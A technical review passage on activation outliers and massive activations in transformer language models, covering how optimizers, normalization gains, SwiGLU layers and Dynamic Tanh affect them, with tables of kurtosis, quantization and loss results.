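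*From Attention to Activation* includes a similar comparison in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with single-gain RMSNorm. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which divides by √v but doesn't average the gradients. With SGD, it was 5.0 with momentum and 3.2 without. The SGD runs were eight times longer, and the one with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam (25.3 against 26.6), so poor training can't explain its low kurtosis. He et al. also found fewer outliers with SGD than with Adam in an image classifier that both trained at similar speeds.

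SGD is too slow for large language models, so the paper proposes OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. It multiplies the gradient of each parameter matrix by a separate fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step there, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. The effect resembles Elhage and colleagues' run with independent rotations, but OrthoAdam puts the rotations in the optimizer and leaves the network's architecture unchanged.

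The main experiments combined OrthoAdam with a modified softmax. In standard attention, the weights a head assigns to tokens must add up to 1, and a head that has no useful information to move often puts most of its weight on the first token. The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator so the weights can add up to less than 1. For tokens after the first, the average kurtosis with Adam and standard softmax ranged from 77.9 in a 60-million-parameter GPT-2 to about 351 in a 1.4-billion-parameter one. With both changes, it was between 3.0 and 7.3 in all four model sizes, and perplexity barely changed.

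The 130-million-parameter models show what each change contributed:

| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam, modified softmax | 10.1 | 7.3 |

On ordinary tokens, nearly all of the improvement came from the optimizer. The first token also needed the change to softmax, which is surprising because these models had single gains. By the symmetry argument, OrthoAdam should have brought every token's kurtosis to about 3 with either softmax. The value of 446 suggests that some step in those runs still depended on the axes.

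### When Adam produces fewer outliers

He and colleagues tested optimizers that compute their rotation from the gradients. SOAP, for example, runs Adam along the eigenvectors of running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. *ARO* shows that an idealized Muon has nearly the same form: it rotates the gradient onto the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, scales each row to the same length, and rotates back. When the stream rotates, the eigenvectors rotate with it, and so does the update.

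Switching from AdamW (the usual version of Adam, with weight decay applied separately) to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in 125-million-parameter models with LayerNorm. These values use He and colleagues' own measure of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1. Perplexity also improved, from 15.40 to 14.80.

Adam's settings also affect outliers. He et al. reduced them by lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, without slowing convergence in that experiment. Raising ε also helped, because a larger ε weakens Adam's rescaling of updates to weights with small gradients. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ kept the peak kurtosis below 10 but significantly slowed training.

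They also found that training with Adam doesn't always produce extreme outliers. Their Outlier Protected block removes the usual normalization layers, shrinks each layer's contribution to the residual stream, and normalizes queries and keys to keep attention stable. A 7-billion-parameter model using this block and trained with AdamW kept kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 for a standard pre-norm model, at about the same loss. These runs covered only 6 billion tokens, but a 1.2-billion-parameter version trained on 90 billion tokens kept kurtosis at least ten times lower than the standard design.

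An identity in the paper helps explain how architecture and optimizer interact. Take n tokens with d coordinates each, and scale the activations so that their average square is 1. Then

n²d × kurtosis + squared overlaps between different coordinates = squared dot products between all pairs of tokens

An overlap is the dot product of two coordinates' values across the tokens, and the pairs on the right include each token with itself. The right side is large when the tokens' vectors are similar. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer where kurtosis peaked, at over 1,000, also had the most similar token vectors. Rotation preserves the dot products on the right, so the total on the left stays the same and only its split between the two terms can change. Similar tokens therefore make high kurtosis possible, but whether it appears along the stored axes depends on something that distinguishes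 those axes, such as Adam.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the outliers with a method efficient enough for large training runs. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, using three changes to the usual recipe.

Training with Muon instead of Adam for the matrices inside the blocks ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed, compared with 75.5% for Shampoo, an older optimizer that also works on whole matrices.

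Single-gain RMSNorm gives each normalization layer one learned gain instead of one per coordinate. Removing the gain worked less well. A small fixed scale slowed early training, and a scale fixed at 1 made later training unstable.

Finally, Park and colleagues added a square matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. They still trained the embedding and unembedding with Adam, because orthogonalizing the updates to such large matrices would have slowed training by another 6%. The added matrices separate Adam's axes from those of the residual stream, much as the shared rotation did in 2023, except that training adjusts them. They start out orthogonal, and after training they can be merged into the embedding and unembedding, which leaves a standard architecture.

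The ablations, each trained on 100 billion tokens, show how much the combination matters. The last column gives the average score on ten benchmarks after rounding weights, activations and the attention cache to four bits.

| Optimizer inside the blocks | Optimizer for embeddings | Gains per normalization layer | Added embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis | Four-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
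| Adam | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 | 26.8 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 | 29.0 |
| Muon | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 361.35 | 26.3 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | yes | 703.23 | 30.4 |
| Muon | Adam | one | no | 66.69 | 36.4 |
| Muon | Adam | one | yes | 0.04 | 37.5 |

Switching the blocks to Muon lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Adding single-gain RMSNorm then reduced it by a factor of about 24, but it remained far from zero, presumably because the embeddings were still trained with Adam. Only the full recipe kept it near zero throughout training, which is consistent with the symmetry argument.

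The kurtosis of 1,818.56 for Adam may be higher than usual for that optimizer. Park and colleagues trained the model with a peak learning rate of 0.005, five times the value labeled "big" by He and colleagues, who found that lower rates produce fewer outliers. An Adam run at a lower rate might therefore have had a lower kurtosis. The learning rate wouldn't explain the differences among the Muon runs.

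Park and colleagues then trained one model with the full recipe and another with Adam, each on one trillion tokens. Kurtosis stayed low throughout training with the recipe. Removing the outliers helped the model lose much less accuracy when its weights and activations were rounded to four bits. It then scored 35.7 on average, while the Adam model scored 26.5 and was close to guessing on several multiple-choice tests. At full precision, the Adam model scored slightly higher, with 45.9 against 44.4.

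Rotating the Adam model after training undoes most of the damage from four-bit quantization. QuaRot, which mixes the residual coordinates and the neurons' values, lowered the model's four-bit perplexity from 14,476 to 16.6. The outlier-safe model reached 14.4 with QuaRot. Much of the damage evidently came from how the activations lined up with the axes in which they are stored.

The neurons in the outlier-safe model also seem to have kept uneven activations. In the version trained on 100 billion tokens, rotating only the feed-forward hidden values before rounding them lowered perplexity from 19.6 to 13.5. The rotation should have made little difference if those values had been distributed the same way in every direction.

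### Separating the gains from the optimizer

The ablations of Park and colleagues don't include Adam with a single gain, so they can't show what the gains contribute under Adam. *From Attention to Activation* has all four combinations for a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with the modified softmax:

| Kurtosis | One gain per coordinate | Single gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 230.4 | 140.0 |
| OrthoAdam | 380.9 | 3.0 |

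Moving to a single gain removed about 40% of the kurtosis with Adam and nearly all of it with OrthoAdam. Switching from Adam to OrthoAdam while keeping the separate gains increased the kurtosis. Because the effect of each change depends on the other, a fixed share of the outliers cannot be attributed to the gains and the rest to the optimizer.

The 2023 experiment doesn't conflict with this, because Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, which can produce outliers by itself. They correctly concluded that the gains weren't necessary for outliers, but they didn't show that the gains were harmless. Similarly, among the normalization layers that He and colleagues tried with Adam, one with no learned gains had the highest kurtosis.

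It is less clear how the gains create outliers under an optimizer that doesn't favour the axes. One plausible explanation is that small initial differences grow through feedback, since a coordinate with a larger gain produces larger inputs to the next matrix and receives larger gradients. The gains are also trained separately for each coordinate, usually with Adam.

Separate gains don't always have such a strong effect. The SOAP model that He and colleagues trained kept LayerNorm's gains and still had few outliers. Their measure would have detected coordinates that are large on most tokens, so the difference from the OrthoAdam result probably comes from the optimizer or the training setup.

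Other comparisons also give reason not to treat Muon as a cure. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest to the median activation in the input to the output layer. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, although Shampoo's update is also rotation-equivariant. The models used the OLMo 2 design, whose output norms privilege the residual coordinates, so the choice of optimizer couldn't have removed every preference for the axes.

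The same experiments show that a model's accuracy after rounding is a poor measure of how privileged its basis is. Vlassis and colleagues took models trained to the same loss and rounded them to four bits. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 63.9% for Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon, nearly the reverse of the order the outliers would suggest. At 760 million parameters, kurtosis didn't predict the accuracy either. Vlassis and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors accumulating across layers, which a measurement at one layer misses. The four-bit scores of Park and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence about the basis than the kurtosis values.

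Switching optimizers after pretraining does little to reduce outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. This is expected, since Muon is not biased toward the coordinate axes but also does nothing to move existing outliers off them.

### Current models trained with Muon

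Muon has become common since these experiments. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, reports that most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use it for their weight matrices. Adam still trains some of the parameters that operate directly on the residual axes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses AdamW for its model's embedding, output head and RMSNorm gains, and for a few small parameters in the residual connections. *MuonIO* (2026) uses the same split between Muon and AdamW as its standard baseline.

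*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) switches the embedding and output head to an optimizer that averages the gradients and then balances the sizes of the update's rows and columns. This optimizer also depends on the residual axes, because one side of each matrix corresponds to the residual coordinates. Training orthogonalizes the update to each attention head's query weights separately, but the update still rotates with the residual stream because each head reads the whole residual vector.

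| Model | Main optimizer for weight matrices | Known exceptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Muon | AdamW for embedding, output head, gains and some small parameters | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Muon | AdamW for gains, biases and scaling factors; balanced updates for embedding and output head | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Kimi K3 | Muon | none listed among the weight matrices | Hernanz |
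| GLM-5.3 | Muon | embeddings, biases and gains, if it follows the GLM-4.5 recipe | Hernanz |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Muon | AdamW for the router, which assigns tokens to experts | Hernanz |
| MiMo-V2.6 | AdamW, then a variant of Muon from mid-training | AdamW for the router | Hernanz |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | AdamW | none | Hernanz |

DeepSeek-V4's training setup resembles the second row of Park and colleagues' ablations, which used Muon in the blocks, Adam on the embeddings and separate gains. The ablation model had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek-V4 is far larger and has a different architecture, but it gives no reason to assume that a model trained with Muon lacks outlier coordinates.

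The available measurements don't settle the question. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) tracks the largest residual value at several depths in models trained with Muon and finds that adding gates to the residual connections lowers it at every depth tested. But a maximum along the stored axes can't show whether they are special without the same measurement along rotated axes.

An experiment by Hernanz shows why the comparison with rotated axes matters. In a model with 55 million active parameters, inputs to the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 with Muon and 0.07 with AdamW, so the tokens trained with Muon shared a strong common direction. Such a direction can produce large entries without lying along any axis. Nobody seems to have published a kurtosis test against rotated axes for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, although anyone with the computing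 power to run these open-weight models could do one.

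## Massive activations in Llama and Qwen models

The outlier coordinates that Dettmers reported are unusually large on many tokens. Llama and Qwen models also produce massive activations, which are rarer and much more extreme. These values are roughly a thousand or more times the typical size and appear in a few fixed residual coordinates at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the four largest values at one depth in Llama 2 7B had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations in that model occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

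### Where they appear and disappear

The tokens with massive activations differ between models. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them. In Llama 2 70B, they also occur at punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in the outlier coordinates that Dettmers had described. By his criteria, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier coordinates and Llama 2 13B has 25, and none of them contains massive activations.

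The two kinds can overlap in other models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found massive activations in coordinates 1423 and 1806 of Qwen3-235B-A22B, and coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early feed-forward layers write the massive activations into the residual stream. The layers in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the totals barely change. Near the end, one or more layers cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

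| Model | Blocks | Feed-forward layers that write the values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | block 2 | feed-forward in block 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | block 4 | feed-forward in block 39, attention in block 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | blocks 4 and 5 | feed-forward in block 27, attention in block 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | block 5 | feed-forward in blocks 45 to 47, attention in block 48 |
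| Qwen3 8B | 36 | block 7 | feed-forward in blocks 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | block 7 | attention in block 40 |

While a token carries massive activations, it usually acts as an attention sink, receiving a large share of attention from many heads regardless of its meaning.

### How a SwiGLU layer produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the mechanism in Llama 2 7B. At the affected tokens, SiLU hardly changes the gate inputs, so the layer behaves like a bilinear layer. Its output in residual coordinate k is approximately

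xᵀSₖx

where x is the normalized input and Sₖ is the symmetric interaction matrix for that coordinate.

For the affected coordinates, this matrix is far larger than for the others, and only in the layers that write or cancel the massive activations. The weights show why. A few neurons have exceptionally large down weights to these coordinates, and their gate and up weights are nearly parallel. A neuron with exactly parallel gate and up weights has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so it squares its reading of one direction. The whole matrix Sₖ accordingly has one dominant eigenvalue λₖ, with a unit eigenvector s, and the output is approximately

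λₖ(s · x)²

Once the gains are folded into the weights, RMSNorm gives every input the same length, √d, where d is the number of residual coordinates. Since s has length 1, s · x equals √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and x. Squaring this gives

output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ × d × cos²θ

The formula printed in the paper, λₖ√d cos θ, omits the square on √d cos θ. The correct formula is λₖd cos²θ. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096. If λₖ were 1 and cos θ were 0.8, the correct formula would give 2,621, about the size of the largest value that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded. The printed formula would give only 51. For an input in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output would be about 1. The layer can therefore produce a massive activation without an enormous eigenvalue if the input points in the right direction.

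The affected coordinates share nearly the same eigenvector s, so they all become large when a token's vector points along it. Their ratio depends on their eigenvalues, not on the angle between the token's vector and s. In the four values from Llama 2 7B, the ratios 2,622 ÷ 1,547 = 1.69 and 802 ÷ 477 = 1.68 are nearly equal, as expected if each pair comes from one token.

The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Each head gives it an attention weight of 1, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, these maps move it towards s. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position, and over 98% produced massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values.

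Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way to the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of normalization gains, which makes them longer than other tokens' embeddings after normalization. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, as the first token must.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B arise in layer 7. In that layer, the first token's vector lies mostly in coordinates where the RMSNorm before the feed-forward layer has large gains, so it comes out of the RMSNorm much longer than the other tokens' vectors. They concluded that the feed-forward layer generates the massive activations and the gains regulate their size.

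### One input coordinate and a few neurons

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) traced massive activations to a single coordinate of the feed-forward layer's input. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, after the normalization layer applied its gains, the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and less than 2 in absolute value in every other coordinate.

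Suppose one input coordinate has a very large positive value v. Each neuron's gate and up inputs are then roughly proportional to v. SiLU switches off the neurons with negative gate inputs, and the values of the remaining neurons grow in proportion to v². The layer's output approaches v² times a weighted sum of their down-weight vectors. For coordinate 894, neuron 1417 has 99.98% of the total squared weight in that sum. Most of its down-weight vector lies in the few coordinates where the massive activations appear.

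| Model | Block | Input coordinate | Sign that triggers the effect | Main neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |

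(The table counts blocks from 1, but coordinates and neurons from 0.)

Mao and colleagues fed the layer random numbers to check that coordinate 894 could trigger the effect without meaningful text. Massive activations appeared when they put the largest number in coordinate 894, but not when they put it in coordinate 0 or 1742.

They also overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next block. The token normally received 89%, but when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, the token's share fell to about 46% and the massive activations disappeared. A pure quadratic form would respond equally to large positive and negative values, so this difference must come from the gate.

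In the same experiment, the first token kept about 89% of the attention for every value of coordinate 894 above −2.5, including values near zero. A large positive value is enough to trigger massive activations, and a large negative one blocks them, but other coordinates can presumably trigger them too.

Mao and colleagues dispute the claim that SiLU is close to the identity. They compared the gate inputs of all the layer's neurons before and after SiLU. At the first token, the cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.86 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the approximation fails for the layer as a whole in several models. But the quadratic growth depends on this approximation only for the few neurons that write the massive activations. Those neurons have large positive gate inputs, where SiLU is close to the identity, so the two accounts differ mainly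 on the rest of the layer.

### What normalization does to the affected tokens

When a vector contains massive activations, normalization shrinks its other coordinates towards zero before each layer reads it. The first pair of values from Llama 2 7B is 2,622 and −1,547. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.2, the root mean square of the vector is 47.6. Dividing by it reduces the two massive activations to 55.1 and −32.5, and the other coordinates to about 0.004.

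With the second pair, 802 and −477, the root mean square is 14.6, and the normalized values are 55.0 and −32.7. The two tokens have massive activations of very different sizes, but the next layer receives almost the same vector from both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity between affected tokens approached 1 after the layer that writes the massive activations.

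Attention can use such a vector as a fixed reference point. A head computes each token's key from that token's normalized vector, so the affected tokens get nearly the same key in every text. If a head's queries match that key better than they match ordinary keys, the affected tokens become attention sinks for that head.

These vectors are also among the least Gaussian in the model. The normalized vector in the example has a kurtosis of about 2,500. A few tokens with such vectors can dominate an average over a whole text, so De Varda and colleagues excluded them.

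### Training without SwiGLU or without pre-norm

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters to see which parts of the design matter. They report training each model on 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to only 10 billion, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint. The sink ratio below is the share of heads that give, on average, more than 30% of their attention to one position in the first half of the text.

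| Change to the baseline | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, pre-norm) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Ungated GELU feed-forward layers | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Linear feed-forward layers | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
| Added output norm | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Output norm, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
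| Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Replacing SwiGLU with ungated GELU lowered the peak by only 12%. The peak varies much more than that with training settings. It was 12,275 without weight decay and 1,848 after training on twice as many tokens, so a 12% difference between single runs is weak evidence about whether SwiGLU or GELU amplifies more. Both can create massive activations in one step, whereas the linear and attention-only models build up smaller ones over several layers.

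Qiu and colleagues compared gates that differ only in shape, using models with 2 billion parameters. The peak activation was 6,000 with SwiGLU and 1,300 with a sigmoid gate, which can't exceed 1 and so prevents quadratic growth. The sigmoid gate raised the loss by 0.011. Gating with SiLU therefore amplifies massive activations, but the GELU result shows that they don't require gating.

Quadratic growth isn't sufficient either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a model with an ungated, quadratically growing activation function on 420 billion tokens. The model normalized the outputs of its layers instead of their inputs, and its kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style baseline.

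Normalization had a larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter models. An output norm, which limits how much one layer can add to the residual stream, cut the peak activation by a factor of seven without hurting perplexity. The models with output norms had smaller outliers even though their architecture gives the residual coordinates more privilege.

The remaining experiments changed attention and the training text. Reducing each head from 128 coordinates to 8 lowered the peak to 291 and the sink ratio to 4.1%. Giving each head a gate computed from the current token's vector lowered the peak to 186 and the sink ratio to 6.4%, with the same perplexity as the baseline. Gates that didn't depend on the text left peaks of about 1,800 to 1,900. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that the sink serves as a makeshift gate and becomes unnecessary when the head has a real one.

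Sinks and massive activations don't always rise and fall together. When the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, the sink ratio dropped to 13% while the peak rose to 38,470.

Some newer models already include such alternatives. Qiu and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in Qwen3-Next or GPT-OSS. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest residual value is 38.5. GPT-OSS gives each head a learned sink that isn't a real token. Both models still have residual coordinates that are large on most tokens. Models often learn very small gains for these coordinates, such as 0.006 where the average is about 1. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the large values serve mainly to increase the root mean square, which shrinks the other coordinates, and that the small gains keep the large values from influencing the next layer.

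Capping residual stream values during training works badly. In the 2-billion-parameter baseline, a cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006.

### The blow-up in Step 3.5 Flash

Massive activations at the first token are stable once a model has learned them. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a related problem that kept growing during training. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 11 billion of its 196 billion parameters for each token. In its deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly, with no visible effect on the training loss, while those of the other experts stayed stable.

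StepFun traced the largest activations to frequent two-token sequences. An expert could specialize in one sequence and predict its second token whenever the first appears. In a pre-norm model, such an expert can make the prediction nearly certain by increasing its output without limit, because the final normalization then shrinks every other layer's contribution.

SwiGLU can easily produce large activations even when the weights are not unusually large. Suppose four neurons have gate inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and the same up inputs. Ignoring SiLU, their products are also (1, 1, 1, 1), a vector of length 2. If both sets of inputs are instead (2, 0, 0, 0), each still has length 2, but the products are (4, 0, 0, 0), which has length 4. StepFun found that the gate and up inputs in the runaway experts had ordinary lengths but were concentrated on the same few neurons. The Muon optimizer accelerated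 the growth of the activations by repeatedly amplifying updates in the same few directions.

StepFun first tried shrinking an expert's weight matrices whenever the norm of their outputs grew too large, but this only delayed the problem. Clipping each neuron's value before the down projection kept the experts stable. StepFun recommends monitoring the ratio of the largest expert output to the median, since the problem isn't visible in the loss.

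By contrast, the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models arise in early layers and depend mainly on a token's position or whether it is punctuation. Step 3.5 Flash also had moderately large activations at punctuation and special tokens in its shallow layers, but they didn't grow rapidly, and StepFun considered them harmless.

### Reading these coordinates

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting just four massive activations to zero in Llama 2 7B made its perplexity infinite and reduced its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting four typical values to zero had no effect. But when they replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%.

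The model therefore depends on these values being present but makes almost no use of how they vary from text to text, so they act like a constant built into the model. The massive values at coordinate 1415 mostly mark the first token or a delimiter, so the damage from setting the coordinate to zero doesn't show that it represents something essential about the text. Replacing a value with its average is a better test of whether it carries information about a particular text.

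The same caution applies to the neurons that produce these values. Neuron 1417 in the second block of Llama-3.2-1B has a very large effect on the residual stream, but its largest activations probably reflect a token's position in the text more than its meaning.

Massive activations also distort sparse autoencoders (SAEs), even though these don't depend on the residual axes. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance by reconstructing little more than that direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

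The SAE features that seem most important can also be specific to one training run. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from several features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important, but another SAE training run uses a different set. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 6% of the 50 most important features had a close match in a second run.

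Leaving out the first token does not always prevent this. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan instead removed that direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important features recurred across runs in the affected models.

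## Dynamic Tanh, an elementwise replacement for normalization

Once the gains are folded away, RMSNorm treats all the residual coordinates alike, because it divides them by one shared number. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) instead passes each coordinate through its own curve, which gives the residual stream a privileged basis that no change of weights can remove. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed it as a replacement for every normalization layer in a transformer:

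DyT(x)ᵢ = γᵢ × tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ

The tanh function is S-shaped. Its output is almost equal to its input near zero and levels off at 1 or −1 for large positive or negative inputs. Each DyT layer learns a single number α shared by all coordinates, and a gain γᵢ and shift βᵢ for each coordinate. It runs faster than normalization because it computes no averages over the vector. Replacing normalization with DyT in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters cut total inference time by 7.8%.

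### The curve behind the design

Zhu and colleagues plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in three trained networks, one each for image classification, speech processing and image generation. LayerNorm rescales all of a token's coordinates by the same factor, so each token's points lie on a straight line. Tokens whose values are more spread out are divided by a larger number, so their lines are flatter. In the deeper layers, the lines for many tokens together formed a curve much like tanh. About 99% of the points lay in the curve's straight central part, and the extreme values came from a few coordinates.

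This led them to suggest that transformers need normalization mainly because it shrinks extreme values. In image classifiers, training diverged when they removed the tanh and kept only α, the gains and the shifts, which fits this explanation.

They then trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens with RMSNorm and with DyT:

| Parameters | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Best starting α before attention | Best starting α elsewhere |
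|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Average scores on 15 benchmarks were identical to three decimal places at every size. A starting α of 0.5 usually worked for the other networks, but the language models needed more tuning. Their best starting α depended on the width of the residual stream and hardly at all on the number of layers. Finding it took training runs of 30 billion tokens. The language models also needed an extra learned scale after the embedding, because the activations were otherwise too small for training to make progress.

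### Derf

In December 2025, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for a better curve. They first varied the shape in an image classifier and found four properties that helped: the curve should be centred on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. They then compared candidates with these properties on image classification and generation. The best was the error function erf, another S-shaped curve, which levels off sooner than tanh. Their layer, Derf, also adds a learned shift s inside the function:

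Derf(x)ᵢ = γᵢ × erf(αxᵢ + s) + βᵢ

On image classification, Derf reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for tanh with the same added shift and 82.3% for LayerNorm. One of the paper's controls gives an idea of the noise in these numbers. A curve and its negative should train equally well, because the next layer's random starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, but swapping one for the other changed accuracy by up to 0.1 points. Derf's 0.2-point lead over tanh is therefore small, while its 0.5-point lead over LayerNorm is more convincing.

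In language modelling, Derf only matched LayerNorm. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a validation loss of 2.94 with either one and 2.97 with DyT. Chen and colleagues tried several starting values of α for DyT and Derf and reported the best result, so the comparison slightly favours both over LayerNorm. In every network tested, DyT and Derf fitted the training data less well than normalization did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve limits overfitting because it can't adapt to each input.

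### Tests in 2026

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters, which are smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model but were tested under more varied conditions. In the 64-million-parameter model, trained on only 1 million tokens, DyT lowered the validation loss by 27% because it kept the model from memorizing the text. With 118 million tokens, DyT raised the loss by 19% in the same model and by 28% in the largest. All these models saw fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the usual amount, so the results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues.

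Verma also found that two of six small Llama-style runs with DyT failed to converge. All three runs with a GELU feed-forward layer instead of SwiGLU converged. Verma suggests that SwiGLU's multiplication enlarges the activations and pushes them onto the flat parts of tanh. The much larger Llama models of Zhu and colleagues trained normally, so careful tuning can presumably prevent the failures.

The optimizer matters too. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained Llama-style models with 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, or about a billion tokens:

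| Layer | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| DyT | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf, α starting at 0.5 | 4.19 | 4.29 |
| Derf, α starting at 0.3 | 4.25 | 3.51 |

Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast as AdamW did, and the activations grew with them. Late in training, 83% of the values in the last block with Muon, and 10% with AdamW, were on the flat parts of erf, where inputs of 10 and 100 give practically the same output. A smaller α removed most of the damage. The gap between DyT and RMSNorm was much wider in Abouzeid's runs than in the longer runs of Zhu and colleagues, but Abouzeid started α at 0.5 and 0.3, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found 1.0 and 0.5 best for a model of this width.

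Alekseev (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this sensitivity in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*. Before training, gradients grow as they pass back through the layers. They grow as a power of the depth with LayerNorm, but considerably faster with tanh or erf, though still more slowly than exponentially. A smaller α weakens this growth. In experiments with image classifiers, Derf models with a smaller α trained stably over a wider range of depths and learning rates.

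### Why the tanh cannot be folded away

In a pre-norm transformer, a matrix always follows a DyT layer, so the gains can be folded into that matrix, just as with RMSNorm. The shifts βᵢ become a constant added to the matrix's output. The remaining elementwise tanh(αx) is applied to the residual stream before the matrix, so the matrix cannot in general undo a rotation of the stream.

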